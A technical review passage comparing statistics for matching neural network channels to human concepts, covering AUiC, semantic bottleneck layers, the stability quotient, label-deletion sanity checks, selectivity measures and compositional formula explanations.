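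The supervised bottleneck has 70 channels, each a weighted sum of the previous layer's channels at the same position. Of these, 59 were trained on parts such as "wheel" and 11 on materials such as "wood", using labels from Broden+, a successor to Broden. The later layers were then trained on Cityscapes to work with the new input. The channels' outputs are graded and can be negative.

The unsupervised bottleneck uses no concept labels. It applies a softmax across its channels at every position, and training sharpens the softmax until one channel has nearly all the weight. At inference, the channel with the most weight at each position outputs 1 and the others output 0, which is called a one-hot code. Some versions have several groups of channels, with one active channel per group.

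On an unsupervised bottleneck with 25 channels in the middle of PSPNet, Network Dissection at its default settings assigned a concept to only 4 channels, while the new method assigned one to 20. The default threshold rule would explain the low count. If a channel outputs only 0 or 1, and outputs 1 at 3% of all positions, its top-0.5% threshold is 1. No output exceeds that, so the channel never counts as firing. A channel that outputs 1 at fewer than 0.5% of positions gets a threshold of 0 and still counts as firing, which may be why four channels were assigned a concept. Any fixed threshold between 0 and 1 would have corrected this failure, so the test is not evidence that searching for the best threshold works better on graded channels.

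Supervised channels allow a more informative check, because one knows what each was trained to detect. For four channels of a bottleneck in the late layer of PSPNet, Losch and colleagues list the two best concepts under each statistic:

| Trained to detect | Best by IoU | Best by mIoU |
|---|---|---|
| hair | torso (0.07), painted (0.06) | person (0.57), hair (0.55) |
| lamp shade | painted (0.07), brown (0.06) | shade (0.58), lamp (0.53) |
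| foot | torso (0.07), black (0.05) | person (0.53), foot (0.53) |
| wood | brown (0.07), painted (0.07) | wood (0.53), floor (0.52) |

IoU misses the trained concept every time, whereas mIoU always ranks it in the top two, and first for "shade" and "wood". Losch and colleagues attribute this to IoU's size bias. In Broden, "painted" covers 1,087.5 pixels per image on average and "hair" only 93.8.

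The published numbers don't support that explanation for every row. The IoU of the background cannot exceed 1, so the IoU of the concept must be at least 2 · mIoU − 1. "Hair" has an mIoU of 0.55, so its IoU at the threshold selected using mIoU is at least about 0.10, or 0.09 allowing for rounding, which is more than the 0.07 for "torso". "Shade" has at least 0.15, twice the 0.07 for "painted". If both columns use the same images, IoU with freely chosen thresholds would have ranked "hair" above "torso" and "painted", and "shade" above "painted". The IoU column must therefore come from less suitable thresholds, and for these two channels the search for a threshold matters more than the background term. For "foot" and "wood", the bound is too low to decide.

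The inequality also shows that a relatively high mIoU can add little to AUiC. The score of 0.53 for "wood" is well above 0.07, but it contributes only 0.06.

A further comparison used a supervised bottleneck in MS-OCRNet, another segmentation network, and a set of labels that lacked some of the concepts the channels were trained on. To the channels trained on eyes, ears and backs, the new method assigned "head", "head" and "torso", the nearest available labels, while Network Dissection assigned "leg", "torso" and "leg". But the new method also assigned "torso" to a channel trained on arms, although "arm" was among the labels.

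### Which bottleneck wins depends on the concepts

Losch and colleagues computed AUiC for the original layers and both types of bottleneck on three sets of concepts. One set, Cityscapes-Classes, consists of the 19 classes the networks are trained to predict. Another, Broden without its scene labels, has 729 concepts, mostly in images that look nothing like street scenes.

They made the third set, Cityscapes-Parts, by labelling 100 randomly chosen Cityscapes images with 40 finer concepts. The labels divide vehicles into wheels, headlights, windows and other parts, and people into head, torso, leg and arm. They also distinguish plain road from cobbles and road markings, and include things that often hide buildings, such as advertisements. All but three of the 40 concepts appear in more than 10 of the images. For the rarest concepts, a threshold could fit the few relevant images very well by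 chance, particularly because AUiC chooses its thresholds on the same images it uses for the final score.

Most of the AUiC values appear only in a chart, so these figures are approximate. On Cityscapes-Classes, the original layers score about 0.05 in the middle of the network and 0.1 near the end, and the unsupervised bottlenecks reach nearly 0.6 in both places. On Broden, the original layers stay under 0.05, and the supervised bottlenecks score highest, with up to 0.2 in the late layers. The supervised bottlenecks improve on the original layers for all three concept sets, and early in the network they are the only ones that do.

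*Semantic Bottleneck Layers*, a shorter account by Losch, Fritz and Schiele, reports that the supervised bottleneck raised AUiC on Cityscapes-Parts from under 0.1 to over 0.3. That version of the dataset had only 11 coarsely labelled images and 38 concepts, so these values aren't directly comparable with the later ones.

The abstract of the 2021 paper reports an improvement of "up to six-fold". The rise from 0.1 to 0.6 matches that figure, but the rise from 0.05 to nearly 0.6 would be almost twelvefold. Such ratios are sensitive to small differences in the starting value. Changing a starting value of 0.05 by only 0.02 changes the ratio greatly.

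Each bottleneck scores higher than the other on the labels closest to its training. The supervised one learned its concepts from Broden+, which draws on the same collections of parts and materials as Broden. The unsupervised one had no concept labels, but it was trained together with the later layers to predict the Cityscapes classes. Losch and colleagues show channels in the late bottleneck of MS-OCRNet for road, buildings and people, with separate channels for pedestrians and riders, which Cityscapes treats as two classes.

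A high AUiC on Cityscapes-Classes may therefore mean mainly that the network computes its answer early. A layer that already contained the finished segmentation would score very well and be easy to read, but it would add little to what the output shows. Channels for wheels and windscreens would be more useful for understanding why the network labels something a car, even at an AUiC of 0.2.

In the 2020 conference version, Losch and colleagues reported improvements of up to fourfold and wrote that supervised bottlenecks offer the greatest inspectability. In 2021 they wrote instead that unsupervised bottlenecks do, partly because nobody has to choose the concepts in advance.

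The comparison is also affected by how the unsupervised bottlenecks were selected. Losch and colleagues trained many and picked the one with the best balance of segmentation quality and AUiC for each position, so they chose partly on the score being compared. For the middle of PSPNet they chose a bottleneck with 50 channels, which lowered the segmentation score by 5.2 percentage points, compared with 0.2 for the supervised bottleneck in the same place. Only 18 of the 50 channels were ever active. A channel that is never active contributes zero, so dividing by 50 instead of 18 would cut the layer's AUiC by almost two thirds.

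### The stability quotient

AUiC is computed with each channel at its best threshold, but a person looking at an activation map sees all its values. A channel might respond strongly to wheels and weakly to many other things, and score well only because the search found the one threshold that separates them. Losch and colleagues therefore added a second number, the stability S.

For each channel they keep the concept c* and integrate its mIoU over the thresholds:

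Λ_k = ∫ mIoU(k, c*, θ) dθ

They then put Λ_k in the place of m_k in the formula for AUiC and divide the result by the real AUiC. By the same derivation as before,

S = Σ max(0, 2Λ_k − 1) / Σ max(0, 2m_k − 1)

If the mIoU is the same at every threshold, Λ_k equals m_k and S is 1. Averaged over the datasets, the values are:

| | Early layer | Middle layer | Late layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original network | 0.034 | 0.077 | 0.099 |
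| Plain bottleneck | 0.004 | 0.069 | 0.082 |
| Supervised bottleneck | 0.047 | 0.099 | 0.099 |
| Unsupervised bottleneck | 0.938 | 0.945 | 0.947 |

The large gap between the last row and the others comes almost entirely from the form of the output. When a channel outputs only 0 or 1, every threshold from 0 up to 1 gives the same mask, and so the same mIoU. Integrated over that range, S is exactly 1 for any nonzero AUiC, regardless of how well the channels match their concepts. A one-hot layer with an AUiC of 0.01 would get the same S as one with 0.6. Values of 0.94 rather than 1 would be consistent with a range in which about one threshold in twenty lies at the upper end, where no channel fires.

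A channel whose activations vary in strength has lower stability, even if it responds to only one concept. For example, a channel might be zero outside wheels and have activations spread evenly between 0 and 1 on wheel pixels. At a threshold just above 0, it detects wheels perfectly. As the threshold rises, it misses more of each wheel, and its average contribution over the whole range is 0.5. A low S can therefore mean that a channel also responds to other concepts, as Losch and colleagues interpret it, or that it responds to its own concept with varying strength.

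The result also depends on the range of thresholds, and the published formula gives no limits for the integral. Consider a perfect 0/1 detector of a concept that covers 1% of the pixels, with Λ as the average over the range:

| Range of thresholds | What happens outside 0 to 1 | Λ | S |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1 | – | 1 | 1 |
| 0 to 2 | the channel never fires | 0.748 | 0.495 |
| −1 to 1 | the channel fires everywhere | 0.503 | 0.005 |

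The same flawless channel can have an S of 1 or almost 0, depending on the thresholds. Thresholds that are too low reduce S far more than thresholds that are too high, because a channel that never fires automatically gets half a point, while one that fires everywhere does not. This matters for the supervised bottleneck, whose outputs can be negative. In layers without an upper limit on activations, a few extreme values could stretch the range in a similar way if the range extends to the maximum activation.

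Stability and alignment can also move in opposite directions. The softmax that cut the supervised bottleneck's AUiC to 0.07 doubled its S to 0.20. Losch and colleagues accept this and say that a channel with weak responses to other concepts can be inspectable without being stable. S may be useful for describing one layer under a stated range of thresholds, but when it is used to compare one-hot layers with graded ones, it mostly reflects whether a layer is one-hot or graded.

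### Later use

Few researchers have used AUiC, and little criticism of it has been published. Doumanoglou, Asteriadis and Zarpalas (2023) presented its clearest successor in *Unsupervised Interpretable Basis Extraction for Concept-Based Visual Explanations*. They looked for a rotation of a layer's activation space in which only a few directions are active at each position, and wanted a score to test whether the new directions match concepts better than the original channels.

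They kept the integral over all cut-offs, but they use plain IoU, integrate from 0 to 1, and don't divide by the number of directions. The integral then reduces to the sum of the directions' IoUs. A second score counts each concept only once, so it equals the sum of the best IoU for each distinct label. Instead of searching for the best threshold, they use the top 0.5% for the original channels, as in Network Dissection, and the thresholds their method learns for their own directions.

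One of Doumanoglou and colleagues' changes clearly improves on AUiC. They choose each direction's label on one part of Broden and compute the score on another, so a chance fit to the first part doesn't inflate the score.

Their results show that the choice of summary can change which set of directions scores higher. On the last layers of ResNet18 and VGG16, they compared their 512 directions with 660 supervised directions, which an earlier method had trained on labelled objects and parts, one for each concept. Their directions scored higher on the plain sum, but the supervised directions scored higher when each concept counted once. For VGG16, even the original channels beat the supervised directions on the plain sum. The two scores use the same IoUs and differ only in whether several directions for the same concept all count.

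Other recent work has kept fixed cut-offs or devised new measures. *Learning Encoding-Decoding Direction Pairs to Unveil Concepts of Influence* (2025) counts 407 interpretable detectors by the old rule of an IoU above 0.04. *CFM* measures how consistently a concept marks the same kind of region by averaging IoU over images where both the concept and the label are present. It therefore leaves out images where the concept is active but the label is absent, which both Network Dissection and AUiC count as errors.

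## Which statistic should compare a channel with a concept

Network Dissection and AUiC both measure how much two sets of pixels overlap, but researchers have used many other statistics to compare channels with concepts, often without explaining their choice. Oikarinen and colleagues compared 18 of these statistics and found that most give a fitting label the same score as one that is far too narrow or too broad.

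### Two vectors and one score

The NeuronEval framework reduces an evaluation to two vectors of equal length. The activation vector a contains the unit's activation on each input, and the concept vector c records whether the concept is present in that input, as a yes or no or as a probability. An input can be an image, a pixel or a word. The score is a function s(a, c).

Methods that look unrelated fit the same framework. Bau and colleagues took the vector c from pixel labels and computed an IoU. When researchers show raters the images that activate a channel most and ask whether a word fits, the raters supply c for those images only, and the share of "yes" answers is the channel's precision. The framework covers what makes a unit respond but not how the unit affects the network's output, which Oikarinen and colleagues consider equally important.

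From here on, the label is treated as the truth unless stated otherwise. Oikarinen and colleagues treat the unit's activity as the truth, so their "recall" is what this report calls precision, and vice versa. Balanced accuracy, AUC and AUPRC also depend on which of the two is treated as the truth, so each has two versions.

### What each statistic leaves out

The wheel channel from the first example fired on 250 of 10,000 pixels, 200 pixels showed a wheel, and 150 pixels were in both groups. The last five statistics in the table accept graded activations, but their values here are for a channel that outputs 1 where it fires and 0 elsewhere.

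| Statistic | Formula | Wheel channel | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| precision | TP / (TP + FP) | 0.60 | concept pixels where the channel is silent |
| recall | TP / (TP + FN) | 0.75 | firing outside the concept |
| F1 | 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN) | 0.67 | true negatives |
| IoU | TP / (TP + FP + FN) | 0.50 | true negatives |
| balanced accuracy | ½ · [TP / (TP + FN) + TN / (TN + FP)] | 0.87 | how rare the concept is |
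| AUC | chance that a random concept pixel has a higher activation than a random other pixel (ties count half) | 0.87 | how rare the concept is, and everything about activations except their order |
| AUPRC | area under the curve of precision against recall over all thresholds | 0.46 | everything about activations except their order |
| correlation | Σ(aᵢ − ā)(cᵢ − c̄) / (n · σₐ · σ_c) | 0.66 | the channel's average and scale |
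| cosine similarity | Σ aᵢcᵢ / (‖a‖ · ‖c‖) | 0.67 | the channel's scale |
| mean activation difference | mean of a where c = 1, minus mean of a where c = 0 | 0.74 | how rare the concept is, and the spread within each group |

For a channel that outputs only 0 or 1, many of these formulas combine precision and recall. F1 is their harmonic mean, and cosine similarity is their geometric mean. If the concept is rare, AUPRC is close to their product, and correlation is close to cosine similarity. F1 also equals 2 · IoU / (1 + IoU), so F1 and IoU always rank channels in the same order.

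Balanced accuracy is the average of recall and specificity, the share of pixels without the concept where the channel does not fire. For a 0/1 channel, AUC equals balanced accuracy, and the mean activation difference equals twice the balanced accuracy, minus 1. The wheel channel fires on 250 pixels, 100 of which contain no wheel, but its specificity is still 0.99 because those 100 are a small share of the 9,800 pixels without a wheel.

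### Deleting and doubling the labels

If "dog" describes a unit correctly, then "poodle" and "animal" should both score lower. Oikarinen and colleagues turned this into two sanity checks that don't depend on what the words mean. The missing labels test deletes each positive label with probability one half. The extra labels test adds positive labels to random inputs until the number of positive labels doubles. The score should fall in both tests.

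The tests covered eight settings, with units from image classifiers, models of bird attributes and two GPT-2 language models. A unit's score counted as falling if it dropped by more than 0.001 on a scale from 0 to 1. To pass, a statistic had to fall for over 90% of the units in both tests, and also in simulations of perfect detectors for concepts of different rarity. The table gives the results on real units.

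| Statistic | Score fell when half the labels were gone | Score fell when the labels doubled |
|---|---|---|
| correlation | 99.4% | 99.9% |
| cosine similarity | 99.5% | 99.3% |
| AUPRC, activity as truth | 95.6% | 99.5% |
| F1 | 93.7% | 99.8% |
| IoU | 93.6% | 99.8% |
| AUPRC, label as truth | 99.2% | 95.6% |
| precision | 98.7% | 0% |
| recall | 45.7% | 99.8% |
| balanced accuracy, label as truth | 64.2% | 99.5% |
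| balanced accuracy, activity as truth | 98.7% | 53.7% |
| AUC, label as truth | 52.8% | 99.99% |
| AUC, activity as truth | 95.0% | 59.2% |
| mean activation difference | 59.8% | 99.3% |
| accuracy | 23.8% | 70.4% |

Only the first five passed. When half the labels were removed, AUC did not fall for 47% of the units, balanced accuracy for 36% and recall for 54%. Random deletion removes hits and misses in the same proportion, so recall stays about the same and rises or falls by chance. Precision never fell when the labels doubled, because extra labels can turn false positives into hits but can't turn hits into false positives.

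The AUPRC that passed treats the unit's activity as the ground truth. The version normally used to judge a detector treats the concept label as the ground truth, and Oikarinen and colleagues call its result inconclusive. It passed on real units but failed in the simulation where the concept was present in half of the inputs. In that case, doubling the number of inputs labeled with the concept labels almost all of them, so precision is near 1 at any threshold.

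Random deletion is a crude model of a label that is too narrow, so Oikarinen and colleagues repeated the tests on an ImageNet classifier with real subclasses and superclasses from WordNet, a database of word meanings. The same statistics did well. IoU fell for 91.6% of the units with the narrower label and for 99.8% with the broader one.

### Why rarity causes the failures

Suppose 100 of 100,000 images show a monarch butterfly, and a channel fires on exactly those 100. Deleting half the monarch labels would leave 50 labeled images, and doubling the labels would give 200.

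| Statistic | 100 labels | 50 labels | 200 labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| precision | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| recall | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| IoU | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| F1 | 1 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| correlation | 1 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| balanced accuracy and AUC, label as truth | 1 | 0.99975 | 0.75 |
| balanced accuracy and AUC, activity as truth | 1 | 0.75 | 0.9995 |
| accuracy | 1 | 0.9995 | 0.999 |

After the deletion, 50 butterfly images count as false positives. Precision is calculated over the 100 images on which the channel fires, so it halves. Specificity is calculated over the 99,950 images that now lack the label, so it barely changes. If half of all images showed butterflies, deleting half of the butterfly labels would lower balanced accuracy from 1 to 0.83.

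The same pattern appears in real data. Each ImageNet class covers about 0.1% of the images, and after the deletion AUC fell for only 21% of an ImageNet classifier's output units. The bird attributes are present in at least 5% of the images, and AUC fell for every attribute.

The airplane channel that Bau, Zhu and colleagues described in 2020 had a balanced accuracy of 85.6%. But if its recall and specificity were both 85.6% and one image in 1,000 showed an airplane, fewer than 1% of the images it picked out would contain one.

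### Passing with a poor threshold

IoU's average of 93.6% includes one bad result. On the output units of a classifier trained on Places365, IoU fell for only 57% of the units when half the labels were removed. A threshold that lets a unit fire on very few inputs would explain this. Under Network Dissection's top-0.5% rule, a channel that fires only on black pixels reaches an IoU of 0.050 if black covers 10% of all pixels. Deleting half of the "black" labels halves the channel's precision, but it also halves the number of labelled pixels the channel misses, so IoU falls only to 0.048. The fixed 0.5% threshold can therefore make IoU almost insensitive to missing labels for large concepts, even though the IoU formula itself passes the test.

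The two settings with hidden units were also somewhat circular. Nobody knows the correct concept for a hidden unit, so Oikarinen and colleagues used the one with the highest IoU at the 0.5% threshold. That choice makes it easy for IoU to fall, because it starts from the highest-scoring concept. Their simulations and the units with known functions don't have this problem.

### A calculation for mIoU

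Oikarinen and colleagues did not test mIoU, the average of concept IoU and background IoU that AUiC uses. For a perfect detector of a concept that covers a share p of the pixels, with p at most one half, a short calculation gives

mIoU with half the labels = ½ · [½ + (1 − p) / (1 − p/2)]

mIoU with twice the labels = ½ · [½ + (1 − 2p) / (1 − p)]

Neither value can exceed 0.75, so mIoU falls by at least 0.25 however rare the concept is. mIoU would pass both tests for perfect detectors. In the butterfly example, the background's IoU stays above 0.99, so nearly all of the drop comes from the concept's IoU. On the AUiC scale, the channel's contribution falls from 1 to about 0.5.

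Deleting labels can, however, raise the mIoU of an imperfect detector of a large concept. Suppose road covers 3,500 of 10,000 pixels and a 0/1 channel fires on 1,000 of them and nowhere else. Its mIoU is 0.504. If half the road labels are deleted at random, the concept's IoU falls from 0.29 to 0.22, but the background's rises from 0.72 to 0.82, because many pixels that the channel missed no longer carry the label. The mIoU rises to 0.519, and the contribution to AUiC rises from 0.008 to 0.038. Plain IoU can rise only by chance when labels are deleted at random. It would take an experiment to find out how often mIoU rises this way with real channels.

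### Units whose function is known

A statistic can pass both checks and still pick the wrong concept. In a second test, Oikarinen and colleagues used units with a known correct label, such as the output unit for "school bus" in a classifier. They scored every unit against every concept and checked whether the correct pairs ranked above the incorrect ones. They summarised each ranking by its own AUPRC, where 1 means that every correct pair came first and random scores give almost 0. Any threshold was tuned on 5% of the units and applied to the rest. The averages over ten settings were:

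| Statistic | Average result |
|---|---|
| correlation | 0.877 |
| cosine similarity | 0.867 |
| AUPRC, activity as truth | 0.841 |
| F1 and IoU | 0.814 |
| balanced accuracy, label as truth | 0.809 |
| recall | 0.804 |
| AUC, label as truth | 0.757 |
| mean activation difference | 0.695 |
| AUPRC, label as truth | 0.690 |
| precision | 0.672 |

Correlation scored highest in five of the ten settings, tying with cosine in one of them. About 70% of its average lead over IoU comes from the two settings with bird attributes, where correlation scored 0.89 and 0.47 and IoU scored 0.64 and 0.28. In the other eight settings, correlation led by an average of only 0.02.

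Balanced accuracy and recall came within 0.01 of IoU, although both had failed the sanity checks. Most wrong candidates in this test are unrelated classes, and almost any statistic is enough to distinguish a school bus unit from a goldfish unit. On 1,000 ImageNet output units, precision reached 0.999 but dropped to 0.08 when broader classes were added as harder candidates, while IoU still reached 0.88 and correlation 0.94.

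The units also match single concepts unusually closely, because most are output units or units trained on the labels used to score them. A hidden channel may respond to several concepts or only to part of one, and Oikarinen and colleagues warn against relying too strongly on the ranking for such channels.

The averages don't show that cosine similarity is sensitive to a constant added to every activation. When Oikarinen and colleagues added 1 to every activation of the units in one bird model, their table shows that cosine's result fell from 0.90 to 0.04, while no other statistic changed. The constant makes every unit look active everywhere, so very common concepts fit it best. But it is unimportant for the network, because the next layer could subtract it. Correlation is the safer choice because it applies the same formula after subtracting the mean.

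### One unit, several verdicts

Long before these tests, researchers had reached opposite conclusions about whether networks contain selective units, partly because they measured selectivity differently. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, used an index borrowed from neuroscience. For each unit they computed its average activation on every class of images, and then

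selectivity = (μ_max − μ_rest) / (μ_max + μ_rest)

where μ_max is the average for the class that activates the unit most and μ_rest the average over all other classes. The index is 0 if all classes activate the unit equally and 1 if only one class activates it at all. It is the mean activation difference divided by the sum of the two means.

Morcos and colleagues pointed out that a unit with a little information about every class gets a low class selectivity value, so they also computed mutual information, which measures how much a unit's activation reduces uncertainty about the class. They compared networks trained with and without batch normalization, a common technique that standardises activations during training, and found that it lowered the units' class selectivity but raised their mutual information. A reader who wants one concept per channel would consider this a loss, even though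 the channels had become more informative.

In *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs*, Gale, Martin and colleagues (2020) applied several measures to the same units. They ran AlexNet on about 1.3 million ImageNet photographs, kept the 721,536 that it classified correctly, and examined some 5,200 units in its last three hidden layers. They defined a unit's precision as the largest share of its 60 most activating images that came from one class. In layer fc7, 1,487 units had a class selectivity above 0.9, but only 14 had a precision above 0.9. The correlation between the two measures across units was 0.38.

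One unit, fc6.1199, looks like a detector of monarch butterflies. Of the 60 images that activate it most, 59 show monarchs, so its precision is 0.98, and its class selectivity is 0.92. But those 60 images include only 5% of the dataset's 1,241 monarchs, and 72 monarchs don't activate the unit at all. These counts give an IoU of 59 / 1,242 = 0.05 at a threshold that selects the top 60 images.

Lowering the threshold includes more monarchs but adds far more other images. Gale and colleagues looked for the threshold with the highest informedness, which is recall plus specificity minus 1, or twice balanced accuracy minus 1. At that threshold, the unit's informedness was 0.82, equivalent to a balanced accuracy of 0.91, yet by their count over 99% of the images above it were not monarchs. Precision at a strict threshold, class selectivity and balanced accuracy would each suggest a good detector,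 even though the unit either misses most monarchs or fires mostly on other things, depending on the threshold.

The measures differ more for other units. Unit fc7.31 has a class selectivity of 0.94, but only 11 of its 100 most activating images belong to one class. Unit fc7.0 scores 0.81 for both maypoles and chainsaws, but the most frequent class among its top images is orangutans. Gale and colleagues attribute this to the many images that don't activate a unit at all. These lower the class averages, so a class can have a high selectivity without supplying the strongest activations. In one of their constructed examples, only one image, from a large class, activates the unit, and the selectivity is a perfect 1. In another, every class activates the unit strongly, and one does so slightly more. If the activations are 0.9 for that class and 0.8 for the rest, the selectivity is only 0.06, even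 though all the top images come from that class.

Gale and colleagues also examined channels that Network Dissection had labelled as bus detectors. The two best channels of a VGG-16 trained on scenes each had an IoU of 0.15 on Broden. In a set of 100,000 ImageNet images, 300 of which showed buses, buses made up 53% of the top 100 images for one channel and 45% for the other. A GoogLeNet channel with an IoU of 0.11 had no buses among its top 100. Gale and colleagues conclude that the label "object detector" is unjustified.

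This conclusion is slightly too strong for the bus channels. Buses would make up 0.3% of a random sample of images, so 53% is a strong preference. ImageNet also gives each photograph only one label, so a bus in the background of a picture labelled "traffic light" would count as an error. The butterfly evidence is stronger, because the unit misses most photographs whose main subject is a butterfly, and having only one label per photograph cannot explain those misses.

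Gale and colleagues concede that the meaning of "detector" is partly a matter of terminology. One standard they consider reasonable is that, at some threshold, a unit has more hits than misses and more hits than false alarms. Its recall and precision then both exceed 1/2, which implies an IoU above 1/3. Network Dissection's IoU cut-off of 0.04 is far below that, though tracing an object's pixels is harder than recognising that an image contains it.

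Newer measures can disagree in the same way. Knauer, Beinrucker and Rodner (2026), in *ConceptTracer*, define a unit's saliency for a concept as the normalised mutual information between them, and its selectivity as that concept's share of the unit's total saliency over all concepts. Selectivity therefore depends on the number of concepts. A unit equally salient for every concept has a selectivity of 1/24 = 0.04 with 24 concepts and 1/354 = 0.003 with 354. Knauer and colleagues saw this effect in TabPFN, a network for tabular data, where broad medical categories and narrower diagnoses formed separate clusters of selectivity. Saliency doesn't depend on the number of concepts, but it ignores direction, so a unit that is inactive only when the concept is present can score as high as one that is active only then.

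Their test for chance results is worth using with other statistics. They shuffle the concept labels among the inputs, recompute all scores and count how often the shuffled data do as well as the real data, correcting for the many pairs of units and concepts tested. Under 1% of TabPFN's units were significantly salient and selective. Network Dissection keeps the best of over a thousand scores for each channel, and a similar test could show how high that best score would be by chance.

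### Thresholds, faulty labels and the cost of labelling

Oikarinen and colleagues suggest that graded statistics did better in their second test because a yes/no threshold discards information, and because counting the same fraction of inputs as firing rarely suits every unit. But a graded statistic can give a good detector a lower score. The wheel channel from the stability example, whose activations on wheels are spread evenly between 0 and 1, has a perfect IoU at a threshold just above zero, but its correlation with a rare wheel label is only about 0.87. IoU is the better choice here for finding where the wheels are, though there is reason to prefer correlation for predicting the activation itself.

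The sanity checks assume that the original labels are complete. If annotators overlooked half of the wheels, the labels would look the same as those in the missing labels test. A perfect wheel channel would then have a lower IoU and correlation because of the omissions, while its recall and AUC would hardly change. Insensitivity to missing labels is therefore an advantage with such data, although it is a failure in the tests. Oikarinen and colleagues accept this for evaluations that use generated images, where unlabelled images may well contain the concept, but they advise against relying only on statistics that are insensitive to missing labels. As one remedy, they propose estimating recall from generated images and precision from raters, then combining the two into F1.

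Much of precision's appeal is that it needs few human ratings. If a channel fires on 0.5% of 100,000 images, raters need to judge only those 500 to measure its precision. Recall, IoU and correlation also depend on the other 99,500, most of which don't show the concept. A popular compromise is top-and-random sampling, which takes half of the inputs from the highest activations and half at random. Oikarinen and colleagues tested it with 25 top inputs and 25 random ones. Correlation on these samples fell for only 60% of the units when the number of positive labels doubled, and its score in the test with known functions dropped from 0.877 to 0.661.

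The butterfly example shows why. Doubling its labels puts a false "butterfly" label on about one in 1,000 of the other images, so only about 2.5% of random samples of 25 contain one, and the score is unchanged in the rest. Oversampling strong activations thus brings correlation close to precision, which also leaves out images where the concept is present but the unit is inactive.

Oversampling doesn't bias an estimate if the calculation corrects for it. *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations* (2025) uses importance sampling, which shows raters the most informative inputs more often and weights each answer to compensate. This estimates how well an explanation fits the unit's activations on all inputs, at about a thirtieth of the cost of uniform sampling. A Bayesian method for combining noisy ratings cuts the number of ratings needed by a further factor of about five.

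## Where the concepts and their labels come from

Any statistic can only compare a channel with the concepts on a list. Bau and colleagues acknowledge that a channel may match a concept that people understand and still score badly because Broden has no label for it. A low score can therefore mean either that the channel responds to a mix of unrelated things or that the list is missing the concept it matches.

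### A channel for dogs and cats

An invented collection of 10,000 photographs has 300 with a dog, 200 with a cat and 1,500 with some other animal. No photograph shows two kinds. A channel fires on the 500 photographs of dogs and cats and on no others. Its score depends on the labels available:

| Labels available | Best label | Precision | Recall | IoU | Contribution to AUiC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
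| dog | dog | 0.60 | 1 | 0.60 | 0.58 |
| animal | animal | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.09 |
| dog, cat | dog | 0.60 | 1 | 0.60 | 0.58 |
| dog, cat, and the operator OR | dog OR cat | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Adding "cat" to the list changes nothing until the method can combine labels, because each channel gets only one.

A second channel fires on the 300 dogs and on 200 photographs of traffic lights. With "dog" as the only label, its IoU is also 0.60, so the score doesn't distinguish a channel for household pets from one that mixes unrelated things. Allowing OR in labels doesn't help, since "dog OR traffic light" would give the second channel an IoU of 1. A person still has to read the two formulas and decide which words belong together.

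### Combining labels into formulas

Mu and Andreas (2020), in *Compositional Explanations of Neurons*, replaced the single label with a formula such as "(water OR river) AND NOT blue". Their beam search first scores every label separately, as Network Dissection does, and keeps the ten best. It then joins each of these to every label with AND, OR or AND NOT, computes the IoU of each new formula and again keeps the ten best. It repeats this step until the formulas reach a maximum length.

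Mu and Andreas applied the method to the 512 channels in the last convolutional layer of a ResNet-18 trained to classify scenes, using 1,105 concept labels. The average IoU rose from 0.059 with one label to 0.099 with up to ten, and longer formulas added little. One channel had the label "bullring" and an IoU of 0.05. A three-term formula raised its IoU to 0.12, and a ten-term formula raised it to 0.17. The ten-term formula lists eight kinds of sports ground and excludes football fields and railings. Mu and Andreas describe the channel as a detector of sports fields in general. This description is much easier to read than the formula, but a person had to write it.

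Some of the gain in IoU is automatic, because a larger set of formulas can't have a worse best member. Suppose a formula overlaps the firing pixels in I pixels and their union has U pixels. Now add, with OR, a label that covers s pixels outside the formula, o of which fire. The new IoU is

(I + o) / (U + s − o)

which exceeds I/U whenever o / (s − o) > I/U. If the IoU is 0.05, a label therefore raises it as long as the channel fires on about 5% of that label's pixels. This is ten times the channel's average rate, so the label isn't arbitrary, but the channel is silent on the other 95%. At an IoU of 0.5, the channel would have to fire on a third of the label's pixels. Channels that match their formula poorly thus pick up extra labels most easily.

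Counting unique detectors also becomes pointless with formulas, because long enough formulas make every channel count as unique, whatever it has learned. Mu and Andreas found that with one label per channel, each label in use applied to 2.6 channels on average. With formulas of up to three terms, 97% of the formulas belonged to a single channel, and with ten terms all of them did.

Mu and Andreas inspected 128 randomly chosen channels to see what the formulas described. They judged 40 (31%) to be polysemantic and 88 to have learned something meaningful. For 28 of those 88 (22% of all the channels inspected), the words in the formula were not obviously related, although the images had something visible in common. For example, "cradle OR autobus OR fire escape" describes a channel that detects vertical rails, for which Broden has no label. These figures depend on Mu and Andreas's own reading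 of the images, but they suggest that missing labels are a common problem.

The beam search can also miss the best formula, because it drops labels early that would have been useful later. With about 1,200 labels, three operators and up to three terms, each channel has about 15 billion possible formulas, and a beam search computes the IoU of only about 54,000. *Guaranteed Optimal Compositional Explanations for Neurons* (La Rosa and Gilpin, 2025) presents a search that provably finds the best one. This search takes over an hour and a half per channel on Broden, about as long as the plain beam search. The beam search had returned a different formula for 9% of the channels in a ResNet, 23% in an AlexNet and 39% in a DenseNet. The optimal formulas improved IoU only slightly, for example from 0.073 to 0.077 for the affected channels in the ResNet.

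Labels with the same score can differ in meaning. For one channel, the beam search returned "(ball pit OR flower) AND NOT dining room". This suggests that the channel ignores ball pits in dining rooms, but the dataset has no such images to support that. The optimal search returned "(flower AND NOT dining room) OR ball pit", which has the same IoU and excludes only flowers in dining rooms, a combination that does occur in the data.

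### Formulas for weaker activations

Formulas can also describe activations below the top 0.5%. La Rosa and colleagues fitted a formula of up to three terms to each of five activation ranges. The average IoU was 0.15, compared with 0.08 for formulas fitted to the top 0.5% and 0.05 for single labels.

That apparently large improvement is doubtful because the lowest range had the highest average, 0.27, and the highest range had only 0.09. In the lowest range, 93% of the channels had formulas such as "black OR blue OR grey". Untrained networks produce the same kind of formula, so La Rosa and colleagues treat them as defaults that carry no information about the channel.

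Such a default would get a high IoU by chance alone. In the lowest range, the formulas covered 54% of the active pixels on average, and 34% of the pixels that fit the formula were active. If a formula and the range independently covered 54% and 34% of all pixels, the IoU would be 0.26, almost exactly the observed average. An IoU from a wide range of activations therefore can't be compared with one from the top 0.5% without allowing for the size of both sets.

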